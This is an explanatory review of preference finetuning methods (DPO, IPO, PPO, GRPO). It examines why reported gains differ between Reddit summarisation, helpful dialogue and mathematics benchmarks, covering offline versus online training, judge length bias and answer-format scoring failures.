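# Why preference finetuning gains differ between summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics

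## Preference finetuning, offline and online

Preference finetuning trains a language model on judgements that one response to a prompt is better than another. It has often raised scores a lot on summarisation and chat but only a little on mathematics. One proposed reason is that much of this training happens offline, on responses that existed before training began, and that this hurts performance more in mathematics than in conversation. This explanation needs careful checking, partly because researchers use "offline" to mean several different things.

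### Pairs, rewards and the KL penalty

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Developers then usually finetune it on example responses to produce a supervised finetuned (SFT) model, which is the starting point for preference finetuning. The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Given a prompt x, it assigns each possible response y a probability π(y|x).

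Preference finetuning uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. These labels are only relative, so even when both summaries of a post are bad, one is still marked chosen.

To get from such marks to a number that training can maximise, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that a judge prefers the first response to the second with probability

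$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. Preference pairs alone therefore can't show whether the responses to a prompt are all good or all useless, but checking them against a known correct answer can.

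Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this model in a recipe that later work has largely kept. They took an SFT model, added a layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to score the chosen summary above the rejected one. With y_c for the chosen and y_r for the rejected response, the loss on each pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

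This gives the reward model. They then trained the policy to write summaries that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting away from where it started:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model π_ref, normally the SFT model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and keeps it near the sort of text the reward model was trained on, where the scores can be trusted.

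### DPO, and one pair worked through

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their starting point is that the objective above has a known solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The best policy is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1, and computing it is hopeless in practice, because it is a sum over all possible responses. But the equation can run the other way, from policy to reward:

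$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only that difference. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

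In a hypothetical example with β = 0.1, the reference model gives the chosen summary of a Reddit post a log-probability of −40 and the rejected summary −38, which makes the rejected summary about 7 times as likely. The policy starts out identical to the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69.

After some updates, the policy gives the chosen summary a log-probability of −37 and the rejected one −42. The log-ratios are now +3 and −4, the gap between them multiplied by β is 0.7, and the loss has fallen to 0.40. The pair's weight in the gradient is σ of the negative of that product, and it has fallen from 0.50 to 0.33, so training concentrates on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can make the model degenerate.

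Suppose the updates had instead changed the log-probabilities of the two summaries to −43 and −48. The log-ratios are then −3 and −10, so the gap is again 7 and the loss is again 0.40, but the chosen summary is about twenty times less likely than at the start. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it doesn't determine where the rest of the probability goes. That may be harmless for a summary, which has many good alternatives, but it is more worrying for a proof or a calculation.

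Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that DPO and the route through a reward model share the same optimum. This equivalence holds for the loss averaged over the whole distribution of pairs, which no real dataset supplies. On a finite dataset, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap in log-ratios between preferred and rejected responses grows, and the policy can drift a long way from the reference. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), a closely related method, replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss, so training pulls the gap towards a fixed target and penalises overshooting it. Several of the cleanest comparisons of offline and online training use IPO.

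### PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, who tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Applied to language, it works in a loop. The policy writes a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and a second network, the value function, estimates how much reward was to be expected at each token. The difference between outcome and expectation is the advantage A. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others, but within limits. If ρ is a token's probability now divided by its probability when the policy sampled it, PPO maximises

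$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

With ε at 0.2, raising a good token's probability by more than 20% doesn't improve the objective any further. This clipping makes it safe to take several passes over the same batch. On seven robot tasks, scored with 0 for a random policy and 1 for the best result, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. In language work, the reward usually arrives only at the end of the response, while the KL penalty is subtracted at each token.

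Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value function, which is typically a network about as large as the policy. It samples a group of responses to each question from the policy, 64 in the original work, and computes each response's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct and a correct answer earns 1, the mean is 0.25, each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. All tokens in a response share its advantage. GRPO also moves the KL term from the reward to the loss. When the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. A later variant described in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) discards such groups and also omits the KL penalty to encourage exploration.

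### Three tasks and how they get their scores

The summarisation task is TL;DR, named after the short summaries that Reddit users attach to their own posts. Stiennon and colleagues filtered about 3 million posts down to 123,169, keeping only those with human summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, and released 64,832 human comparisons of summaries. The usual score is a win rate, the share of posts on which a judge prefers the model's summary to the poster's. Their judges were paid labellers, who agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Later papers mostly use a language model as the judge. In a typical prompt, printed in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024), the judge is told to compare the two summaries in one sentence, then choose the one that better covers the important points without irrelevant detail.

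The standard source of preference pairs for helpful dialogue is a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers held open-ended text conversations with models, mostly of 52 billion parameters. At each turn the worker saw two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one. The researchers deliberately left "helpful" for the workers to interpret. For a sister dataset on harmlessness, workers picked the more harmful response. Rafailov and colleagues score the helpful dialogue task by having GPT-4 compare the model's response with the one the crowdworker chose.

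Researchers now often measure helpfulness with two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. In both, the model responds to a set of instructions and a strong language model judges its answers. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) runs both benchmarks with two judges, GPT-4-1106 and GPT-4o, and reports the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for a judge's bias towards long answers. Some of the prompts are mathematics or code, so helpfulness as measured by these benchmarks overlaps a little with the mathematics task.

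Mathematics benchmarks need no judge because each problem has a reference answer. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems and MATH of harder competition problems; Math500 is a 500-problem subset of MATH. Accuracy is the share of problems on which the model's final answer matches the reference, as checked by a program called a verifier. The verifier has to treat 2/4, 0.5 and 1/2 as the same answer, so Lanchantin and colleagues use an open-source toolkit. They also drop proofs from their training problems, because matching answers cannot grade a proof, and multiple-choice questions, because a model can guess. This kind of verifier checks only the final answer, so a solution with faulty working still counts as correct if it reaches the right number.

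Training pairs can also come from sampling several solutions to a problem and using a verifier to select a correct one as chosen and a wrong one as rejected. As with GRPO, a problem that the model always or never solves provides no training signal.

### Four things that "offline" and "online" run together

Preference finetuning setups differ in who or what wrote the responses. Responses from the model being trained are on-policy data, and responses from any other model or person are off-policy. The DPO recipe samples both responses in each pair from the reference model, but Rafailov and colleagues used public datasets. Their TL;DR pairs came largely from a different, similarly trained SFT model, and their dialogue pairs came from an unknown model. For dialogue, they first finetuned their model on the chosen responses so that it would be more likely to generate responses like those in the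 pairs.

Even responses that a model wrote itself can become outdated. If it writes them all before training, it can then change so much that they no longer resemble its output. Lanchantin and colleagues vary how old the responses can get. One copy of the model trains while another writes responses, and every s updates the second copy receives the first one's weights. With s = 1, the responses always come from the current policy, which is online training. With s = ∞, the copies synchronise only before training starts, which is offline training. They call training with intermediate values semi-online, and they try s = 10 and 100 for mathematics and 5 and 10 for instructions. The reference model in the DPO loss can stay fixed or be updated along with the writing copy, so two runs with the same s may still differ.

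Preference labels can come from humans, a verifier or a language model. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes a method in which a language model picks the better of two new samples at every step. Most commonly, a reward model learns from a fixed set of human-labelled pairs and then labels new responses throughout training. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) stress in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* that such an online run receives no human judgement that the offline run lacked. It therefore isn't obvious that the online run should do better. A verifier, by contrast, gives each new solution a new label that is nearly always right.

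The loss, the last of the four, is only loosely linked to the others, though people often take DPO to mean offline and PPO to mean online. The DPO and IPO losses work on any pair, regardless of who wrote it or when. Calandriello and colleagues run IPO online by changing only where the pairs come from. PPO is more restricted, since its ratio ρ assumes that a recent version of the policy wrote the response. Online training also doesn't require a contrast between two responses. *DeepSeekMath* includes a method that samples solutions from the current policy, keeps the correct ones and finetunes on them with the ordinary supervised loss, as well as an offline version that samples only from the SFT model.

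Older papers use "offline" and "online" differently again. Stiennon and colleagues call their setting offline because they collected human labels in large batches, though their PPO runs sampled from the current policy throughout. Bai and colleagues use "online" to mean that they collected new human labels and retrained their models roughly every week.

The table lists the combinations that matter most for the uneven gains. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model with both DPO and PPO on the same preference datasets, and the table includes their PPO runs.

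| Training run | Who wrote the responses | When | Who or what labels them | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, dialogue | an unknown language model | before training | crowdworkers | DPO |
| Tang and colleagues, offline | the sources of a fixed dataset | before training | labels fixed in advance | IPO |
| Tang and colleagues, online | the policy | at every step | a preference model fitted to the same fixed pairs | IPO |
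| Ivison and colleagues, PPO | the policy | during training | a reward model fitted to the pairs that DPO trains on | PPO |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, offline | the starting model | before training (s = ∞) | a verifier or a reward model | DPO |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, semi-online | the policy | refreshed every s steps | a verifier or a reward model | DPO |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, online | the policy | at every step (s = 1) | a verifier or a reward model | DPO or GRPO |

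These runs differ in which factors they can isolate. When Ivison and colleagues compare DPO with PPO on the same pairs, the writer of the responses, the age of the responses, the labeller and the loss all change, so any of them could cause a gap between the two methods. Tang and colleagues hold the loss fixed, but their online runs replace the dataset's labels with a model's. The DPO runs of Lanchantin and colleagues come closest to varying only the age of the responses, since they use the same grader and loss at every value of s. But even their offline run trains on the starting model's own responses, so the comparison doesn't measure any harm from training on another model's text.

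## How large the gains are on each task

Most of the evidence that preference finetuning helps summaries and chat much more than mathematics comes from papers published between 2020 and 2024. More recently, developers of open models have reported how their models score after each stage of training. Mathematics improves in these results too, though with different training data and often a different kind of grader.

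### Summarisation

In summarising Reddit posts, training on human feedback helped more than making the model ten times larger. Stiennon and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback won 61% of comparisons with the posters' own summaries, while a supervised model ten times its size won 43%.

Part of the gain came from the models learning to write longer summaries. When the researchers controlled for length, the preference for the models' summaries over the posters' dropped by about 5 percentage points, though the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries were still preferred about 65% of the time. At that size, length explained about a third of the gap between the feedback model and the supervised one. Labellers also gave the larger feedback model's summaries the top score on a seven-point scale 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size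 and 23% for the posters. The feedback model improved most in how much of the post's important information it included.

Later work with open models has found similar gains. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduces the experiment on several sizes of the Pythia language model. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) compares the PPO model's summaries with the SFT model's rather than with those written by Reddit users, which measures more directly what preference finetuning adds. With GPT-4 as judge, the PPO summaries won 70.4% of comparisons for Pythia-2.8B and 68.4% for Llama-2-7B, where 50% would mean no improvement.

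The original DPO experiments used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 preferred the DPO summaries to the posters' own about 61% of the time, and the PPO summaries 57% of the time. The measured gain was much larger with GPT-4 as the judge than with people. When PPO summaries were compared with the SFT model's, GPT-4 preferred PPO 68% of the time, while people preferred it 57% of the time in a small sample of 122 responses.

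### Helpfulness

In tests by Bai and colleagues, crowdworkers clearly preferred the 52-billion-parameter model after feedback training to the same model before it. They also preferred the feedback-trained model's responses to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers advise caution because the test was not adversarial and may not represent real-world tasks.

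New human labels contributed to these gains. The researchers trained one model on about 44,000 comparisons of responses from their earliest assistant. They trained another on the same number of comparisons, split equally among responses from the earliest assistant, a version that returned the best of several samples, and models that had already had feedback training. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixed data, so the benefit of the new labels didn't come just from having more data.

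The DPO experiments on helpful dialogue used a much smaller model, Pythia-2.8B. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the responses crowdworkers had chosen. It did about as well as sampling 128 responses and keeping the one with the highest reward-model score.

These early papers contain little about mathematics. Bai and colleagues checked for side effects on standard benchmarks and found that feedback training made small models worse and large ones somewhat better, at least when the prompt contained no worked examples. Those benchmarks covered question answering, common sense, trivia and story completion, with a separate test for code, but none measured mathematics on its own.

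### Mathematics after training on chat pairs

In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) measured chat and mathematics performance on the same models. They compared nine offline losses, including DPO, IPO and their own SimPO, which drops the reference model and uses a response's average log-probability per token as its reward. They tuned each loss separately and ran it in four setups.

In the two "Base" setups, they finetuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on public conversations and then trained them on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general prompts with responses from several language models and preferences from GPT-4. In the two "Instruct" setups, they started from versions the developers had already finetuned to follow instructions. Each of these models wrote five responses to every UltraFeedback prompt, and a ranking model picked the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one.

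The table gives scores before and after DPO, and the range of GSM8K scores across all nine losses. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | GSM8K, worst to best loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 8.4 → 15.1 | 40.4 → 53.1 | 28.1 → 21.8 | 4.8 to 42.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 17.1 → 26.8 | 66.8 → 66.7 | 40.5 → 40.3 | 35.3 to 40.3 |
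| Llama-3-Base | 6.2 → 18.2 | 45.3 → 53.5 | 46.3 → 38.7 | 22.7 to 50.0 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 26.0 → 40.3 | 51.7 → 59.0 | 68.7 → 49.8 | 43.9 to 67.4 |

Across 36 training runs, covering nine loss functions in each of four setups, AlpacaEval 2 scores rose in all 36 and TruthfulQA scores in 33, but GSM8K scores fell in 29. Preference finetuning therefore usually lowered mathematics scores in these runs.

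GSM8K scores also varied the most of any benchmark. On Mistral-Base, a ranking loss called RRHF cut the score from 28% to 5%, while ORPO, which adds an ordinary supervised loss on the chosen response, raised it to 42%. Meng and colleagues suggest that this supervised term protects mathematical performance. Their results support that only in the Base setups, since ORPO lowered GSM8K by about 4 points on both Instruct models. They list several other possible causes of the declines, including the choice of training data, the hyperparameters, and a mismatch between the chat formats used in training and evaluation.

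The Instruct runs partly test the offline explanation. The models trained on their own responses, and GSM8K scores still fell under all nine losses, so training on other models' text can't be the whole problem. But the models wrote all those responses before training began, so the runs don't show whether responses generated during training would have helped.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, found the same pattern on a Mistral model, where DPO lowered GSM8K from 38.8 to 31.8 and raised TruthfulQA from 43.0 to 53.1. But on Llama-3-Instruct, DPO lowered GSM8K by only 0.3 points, compared with 18.9 points in Meng and colleagues' results. Both groups started from the same public model and trained it on its own responses. One difference is that Liu and colleagues used pairs ranked by ArmoRM, a stronger reward model than the ranker used for the *SimPO* table, and better labels may have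 prevented the larger drop.

The two groups got different GSM8K scores for Llama-3-Instruct before any preference finetuning, 68.7 and 75.7. This 7-point gap is as large as the drop that Liu and colleagues report for DPO on Mistral, so answer formats and other details of the evaluation could account for some of the apparent harm from preference finetuning.

Liu and colleagues call the declines on mathematics and general knowledge an "alignment tax" and argue that such benchmarks are somewhat unrelated to the purpose of alignment. That may be a reason to tolerate a lower GSM8K score, but it doesn't explain why the score fell.

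### Open pipelines, stage by stage

More recent pipelines add a stage of reinforcement learning against verifiers after preference finetuning. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that this stage consistently improved scores at both model sizes it compares. The paper covers a family of open models, and its evaluation follows the earlier Tülu 3 project.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the successor "Think" models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Their developers finetuned them on about 2.3 million examples with such reasoning, then applied DPO, then trained them against verifiers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the DPO stage used about 200,000 pairs and that the verifier stage used a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty on about 105,000 prompts.

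The table shows the score after supervised finetuning and the points each later stage added or removed. The developers first stopped the 32-billion-parameter model's verifier training at 750 steps, then continued it to 2,300 and released the result as Olmo 3.1. AIME is a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and OMEGA is a mathematics benchmark with 55 subtasks.

| Model and benchmark | After SFT | DPO | Verifier training | Longer verifier training |
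|---|---|---|---|---|
| **32B** AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | +9.5 | −4.4 | −5.1 |
| **32B** AIME 2024 | 73.5 | +2.5 | +0.8 | +3.8 |
| **32B** AIME 2025 | 66.2 | +4.5 | +1.8 | +5.6 |
| **32B** OMEGA | 43.1 | +2.1 | +5.4 | +2.8 |
| **32B** MATH | 95.6 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| **7B** AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | +6.7 | +1.5 | – |
| **7B** AIME 2024 | 69.6 | +5.0 | −3.0 | – |
| **7B** AIME 2025 | 57.6 | +5.1 | +1.9 | – |
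| **7B** OMEGA | 37.8 | +2.7 | +4.5 | – |
| **7B** MATH | 94.4 | −2.0 | +2.7 | – |

Some of these changes are too small to mean much. When the developers repeated their evaluations, scores typically varied by about 1.2 points on AlpacaEval and 0.5 on AIME 2024 and OMEGA. The 32B model had almost no room to improve on MATH, so its flat scores there aren't evidence that either method fails at mathematics.

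On the harder benchmarks, verifier training raised the 32B model's scores over both runs by 7.4 points on AIME 2025 and 8.2 points on OMEGA. The AIME gain removed about a quarter of the errors that remained after DPO. Scores had not fully levelled off when the developers stopped training for lack of compute.

But DPO also raised scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics benchmark, by about 5 points at both model sizes, more than the first round of verifier training did. DPO is an offline method here as well, so training on responses collected beforehand evidently doesn't rule out a gain in mathematics.

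The pairs had changed. The developers began with reasoning responses written by another model, Qwen3 32B, and found that further supervised finetuning on them made their own model worse. So they used those responses as the chosen half of each pair and matched them with much worse ones. They call this approach Delta Learning, after the difference in quality between the two responses. Apparently, a model that can no longer learn by imitating a response can still learn from how that response differs from a bad one. For UltraFeedback's pairs, GPT-4 instead judged which response to a general prompt was better, and Meng and colleagues note that the dataset focuses mainly on helpfulness.

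The 32B model got worse at chat during verifier training, while its mathematics improved. It lost all 9.5 points that DPO had added on AlpacaEval 2, returning to its score after supervised finetuning. The 7B model lost nothing on chat, so verifier training doesn't always reduce chat performance, though the 7B model also had no second, longer run.

The contrast between stages is even stronger in precise instruction following, where a program can check whether a response obeys each constraint. On IFBench, which tests this, DPO lowered the 32B model's score from 37.0 to 34.4, and verifier training then raised it to 68.1, a much larger gain than any in mathematics. This suggests that large gains from verifier training depend more on whether a program can check the answers than on whether the subject is mathematics.

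The stage scores don't measure what each method would achieve alone. The Olmo developers found that verifier training helped more after DPO than directly after supervised finetuning, so some of the later gain may depend on the earlier stage. These stages also don't account for most of the models' mathematical ability. The 7B base model's average on a separate set of mathematics benchmarks had already risen from 23.5 to 59.8 during midtraining, a late phase of pretraining in which the developers emphasised scientific and mathematical data.

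### What is left to explain

Verifier training has produced large gains on hard mathematics, and offline DPO has produced useful gains when developers chose the pairs to teach reasoning. The common summary that preference finetuning brings large gains on chat and modest ones on mathematics describes only offline training on general chat pairs, and even there GSM8K scores usually fell.

The verifier stage is online and the chat-pair experiments were offline, but the verifier stage also has a more reliable grader, a different loss and a starting model that had already learned to reason at length. Comparing them therefore doesn't establish that mathematics needs online training. The Olmo 3 DPO stage shares some of these advantages without being online. Testing the effect of online training would require switching from offline to online while holding the starting model and each task's grader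 and loss fixed. This would show whether the switch improves mathematics more than it improves summaries and chat, and how much of the difference between the tasks remains afterwards.

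## Whether win rates and accuracies can be compared

A 10-point gain in win rate and a 10-point gain in accuracy aren't the same amount of improvement. Some of the gap in gains between chat and mathematics could therefore come from how researchers score the two tasks rather than from what the models learned.

### How prompt difficulty cancels

A hard prompt makes both responses in a comparison worse, but the judge only has to pick the better one, so the difficulty largely cancels out in a win rate. It doesn't cancel out in accuracy, because an improvement counts only when it changes a wrong answer to a right one.

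A hypothetical example gives an idea of how much this can matter. Suppose the quality of a model's responses varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and training improves every response by 1. When a judge compares a new response with an old one, the difference in quality averages 1 and has a standard deviation of √2, since both responses vary. The new model's win rate against the old one is then

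$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2+1^2}}\right) \approx 76\%$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Now suppose the model solves a problem whenever the quality of its response exceeds the problem's difficulty. Difficulties across the test have a standard deviation of 3 and centre on the old model's average quality, so the old model solves half the problems. The new model solves

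$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1^2+3^2}}\right) \approx 62\%$$

The same improvement adds 26 points to the win rate and 12 to accuracy. The two models get the same result on about 83% of mathematics problems, because most are too easy or too hard for the improvement to matter. The new model alone solves about 15%, and the old model alone about 2.5%. If researchers counted only the problems that exactly one model solved, the new model's win rate would be 86%.

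The shrinkage depends on how much the problems vary in difficulty. With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 3, accuracy also rises to 76%. If all the problems were equally difficult, it would rise to 84%, more than the win rate, because each test involves one varying response rather than two. But variation in difficulty can't turn an improvement into a decline, so it can't explain why GSM8K scores usually fell after training on chat pairs.

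### Log-odds as a partial common scale

One way to put win rates and accuracies on a more similar scale is to convert each share p to its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and the same change in log-odds is worth fewer percentage points near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Log-odds suit win rates because, under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of winning on a prompt equal the difference in reward between the two responses.

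The table applies it to the hypothetical improvement of 1, including a case where the old model already solves 90% of the problems.

| Score | Before | After | Points gained | Log-odds gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the old model | 50% | 76% | 26 | 1.15 |
| Accuracy, difficulty spread of 1 | 50% | 76% | 26 | 1.15 |
| Accuracy, difficulty spread of 3 | 50% | 62% | 12 | 0.51 |
| Accuracy, difficulty spread of 3, high start | 90% | 94.5% | 4.5 | 0.65 |

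The gain from 50% looks almost three times as large as the gain from 90% in percentage points, but the two are fairly close in log-odds. The gain in win rate is still about twice as large as either, because the conversion to log-odds uses only the overall score and doesn't account for how much the problems varied.

Converting win rates to log-odds doesn't remove the influence of the opponent. Ivison and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt from their SFT model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. This raised the win rate from 78.9% to 92.6% on the first version of AlpacaEval, and from 5.0% to 22.4% on AlpacaEval 2, which has a stronger opponent. The same procedure added 1.2 to the log-odds on the first version and 1.7 on the second.

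Log-odds also don't measure how much an improvement is worth. If training gave every response a slightly clearer opening sentence and the judge always noticed, the win rate against the old model would approach 100%, but accuracy in mathematics wouldn't change.

### Judges that prefer long answers

Language-model judges tend to favour long answers, and preference finetuning often makes answers longer. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of length by asking models either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for detail, a difference of 41 points without any training.

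To correct for length, they fit a regression to the judge's preferences. For a model m, an opponent b and an instruction x, it predicts the log-odds of a win as

$$(\theta_m-\theta_b)\;+\;\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta L}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta L)}\right)\;+\;(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x$$

The first term represents the general difference between the models. The second depends on ΔL, the difference in length between their answers, and its tanh function limits the effect of very large differences. In the third, γ_x is the instruction's difficulty, which cancels out when it affects both models equally, as in the hypothetical example. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the second term set to zero.

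With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Open models with preference finetuning lost the most places in the benchmark's ranking. One Mistral model trained with DPO fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, and its answers averaged 2,616 characters against the opponent's 2,049.

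The correction for length is incomplete. An older GPT-4 model still scored 21.6% when its answers were concise and 33.8% when they were verbose. The correction can also remove too much, since a longer answer may be better because it includes more useful information. Other biases, such as a judge's preference for lists, stay in the score unless researchers add terms for them.

Length doesn't seem to account for most of the gain from preference finetuning on chat. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that DPO lengthened Llama-3-Base's answers from 976 to 1,644 characters on average. The raw win rate rose from 4.0% to 14.4% and the length-controlled win rate from 6.1% to 16.9%, so the gain was about the same with or without the length control.

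When the differences between methods are smaller, the choice of score can decide which one looks better. Xiao and colleagues propose cutting the longer response in each training pair to the length of the shorter one. On Llama-3-Instruct, this made DPO's answers about a fifth shorter, raising its length-controlled win rate from 65.9% to 70.4% but lowering its raw win rate from 63.3% to 58.2%.

The reward model can also introduce a preference for length. *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, includes pairs in which a concise answer is better than a verbose one. Policies trained with reward models that chose correctly more often tended to do relatively better under AlpacaEval's length control.

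### Judges that share the reward model's tastes

A policy can also score well because the judge has similar preferences to the grader used in training. Ivison and colleagues trained reward models on GPT-4's preferences, and AlpacaEval 2 uses a GPT-4 judge. When they weakened the KL penalty, which allowed more optimisation for the reward model's score, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate reached its highest value while GSM8K accuracy dropped. They think the overlap in preferences probably explains the high win rate.

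Training for longer had a similar effect. Ivison and colleagues extended their best PPO run from the usual one pass over the training prompts to three. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 kept improving, while scores on GSM8K peaked after one pass and then declined. Scores on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow explicit instructions, peaked after half a pass. Scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, barely changed.

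IFEval measures something chat users care about, but a program scores it instead of a judge, and its scores fell even earlier than those in mathematics. The split in this run was therefore at least as much between a benchmark judged by GPT-4 and benchmarks scored by a program as between chat and mathematics. Someone who evaluated only AlpacaEval 2 and GSM8K would find a larger gap between the two tasks after three passes than after one, and part of that increase could come from the judge's overlap with the reward model.

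The later AlpacaEval gains may still have been real improvements that came at the expense of other abilities. A judge with different preferences would help to settle this. Dubois and colleagues compared three judges on five models and found much the same ranking with each. Mistral Large scored 45.5% when it was the judge and 32.7% when GPT-4 was, but it still ranked Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 above itself. This is reassuring for comparisons between finished models from different companies, but less so for a policy that training has pushed towards one judge's preferences.

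Random mistakes by a judge pull win rates towards 50%. A judge that picked the wrong response at random a third of the time would turn a true win rate of 76% into 59%. Xiao and colleagues report that AlpacaEval's GPT-4 Turbo judge agrees with human labels about 66% of the time. People also disagree with each other, so the judge isn't necessarily wrong in the other 34% of cases, but chat scores probably contain much more random error than a verifier's scores.

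### Correct answers in the wrong format

A program that grades mathematics answers may mark a correct answer wrong because it can't find the answer in the response. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a severe case. Its method, Selective DPO, trains several models with DPO on parts of the dataset and measures their loss on the remaining pairs. It then trains the final model only on the pairs with the lowest loss, in this case the easiest half of UltraFeedback.

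On a Mistral model, Selective DPO reached a length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 27.1%, compared with 15.1% for ordinary DPO. But GSM8K accuracy fell from 40.7% before preference finetuning to 30.4% with ordinary DPO and to 14.5% with Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues found that the model often gave the correct number in a conversational sentence instead of after the marker that GSM8K's scoring requires.

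The second reason they give is that the hard pairs they removed included much of the mathematics. When they kept the easiest 60% of pairs instead of 50%, accuracy recovered to 28.6%. The additional pairs could have preserved the model's mathematical ability, its answer format or both. Counting how many of the rejected answers were correct would distinguish between these effects. Selective DPO left GSM8K accuracy within 2 points of its starting value on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, so the problem isn't inherent to the method.

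*CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar failure through the stages of training, though on multiple-choice questions rather than mathematics. The model was told to return only the letter of its answer, and it did so in 99% of cases before supervised finetuning, 70% after it and 10% after DPO. When choosing preference pairs, the researchers had favoured long responses, required the chosen answer to be longer than the rejected one, and given no reward for following format instructions.

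After DPO, the larger model's accuracy on 84 questions about Hong Kong law fell from 89.3% to 77.4%, a loss of 10 correct answers. Formatting could explain the whole decline, because 29 of the model's responses didn't begin with an option letter. But those responses weren't all marked wrong. The model got 65 questions right and only 55 responses began with a letter, so the scoring program must have found the answer in at least 10 of the others.

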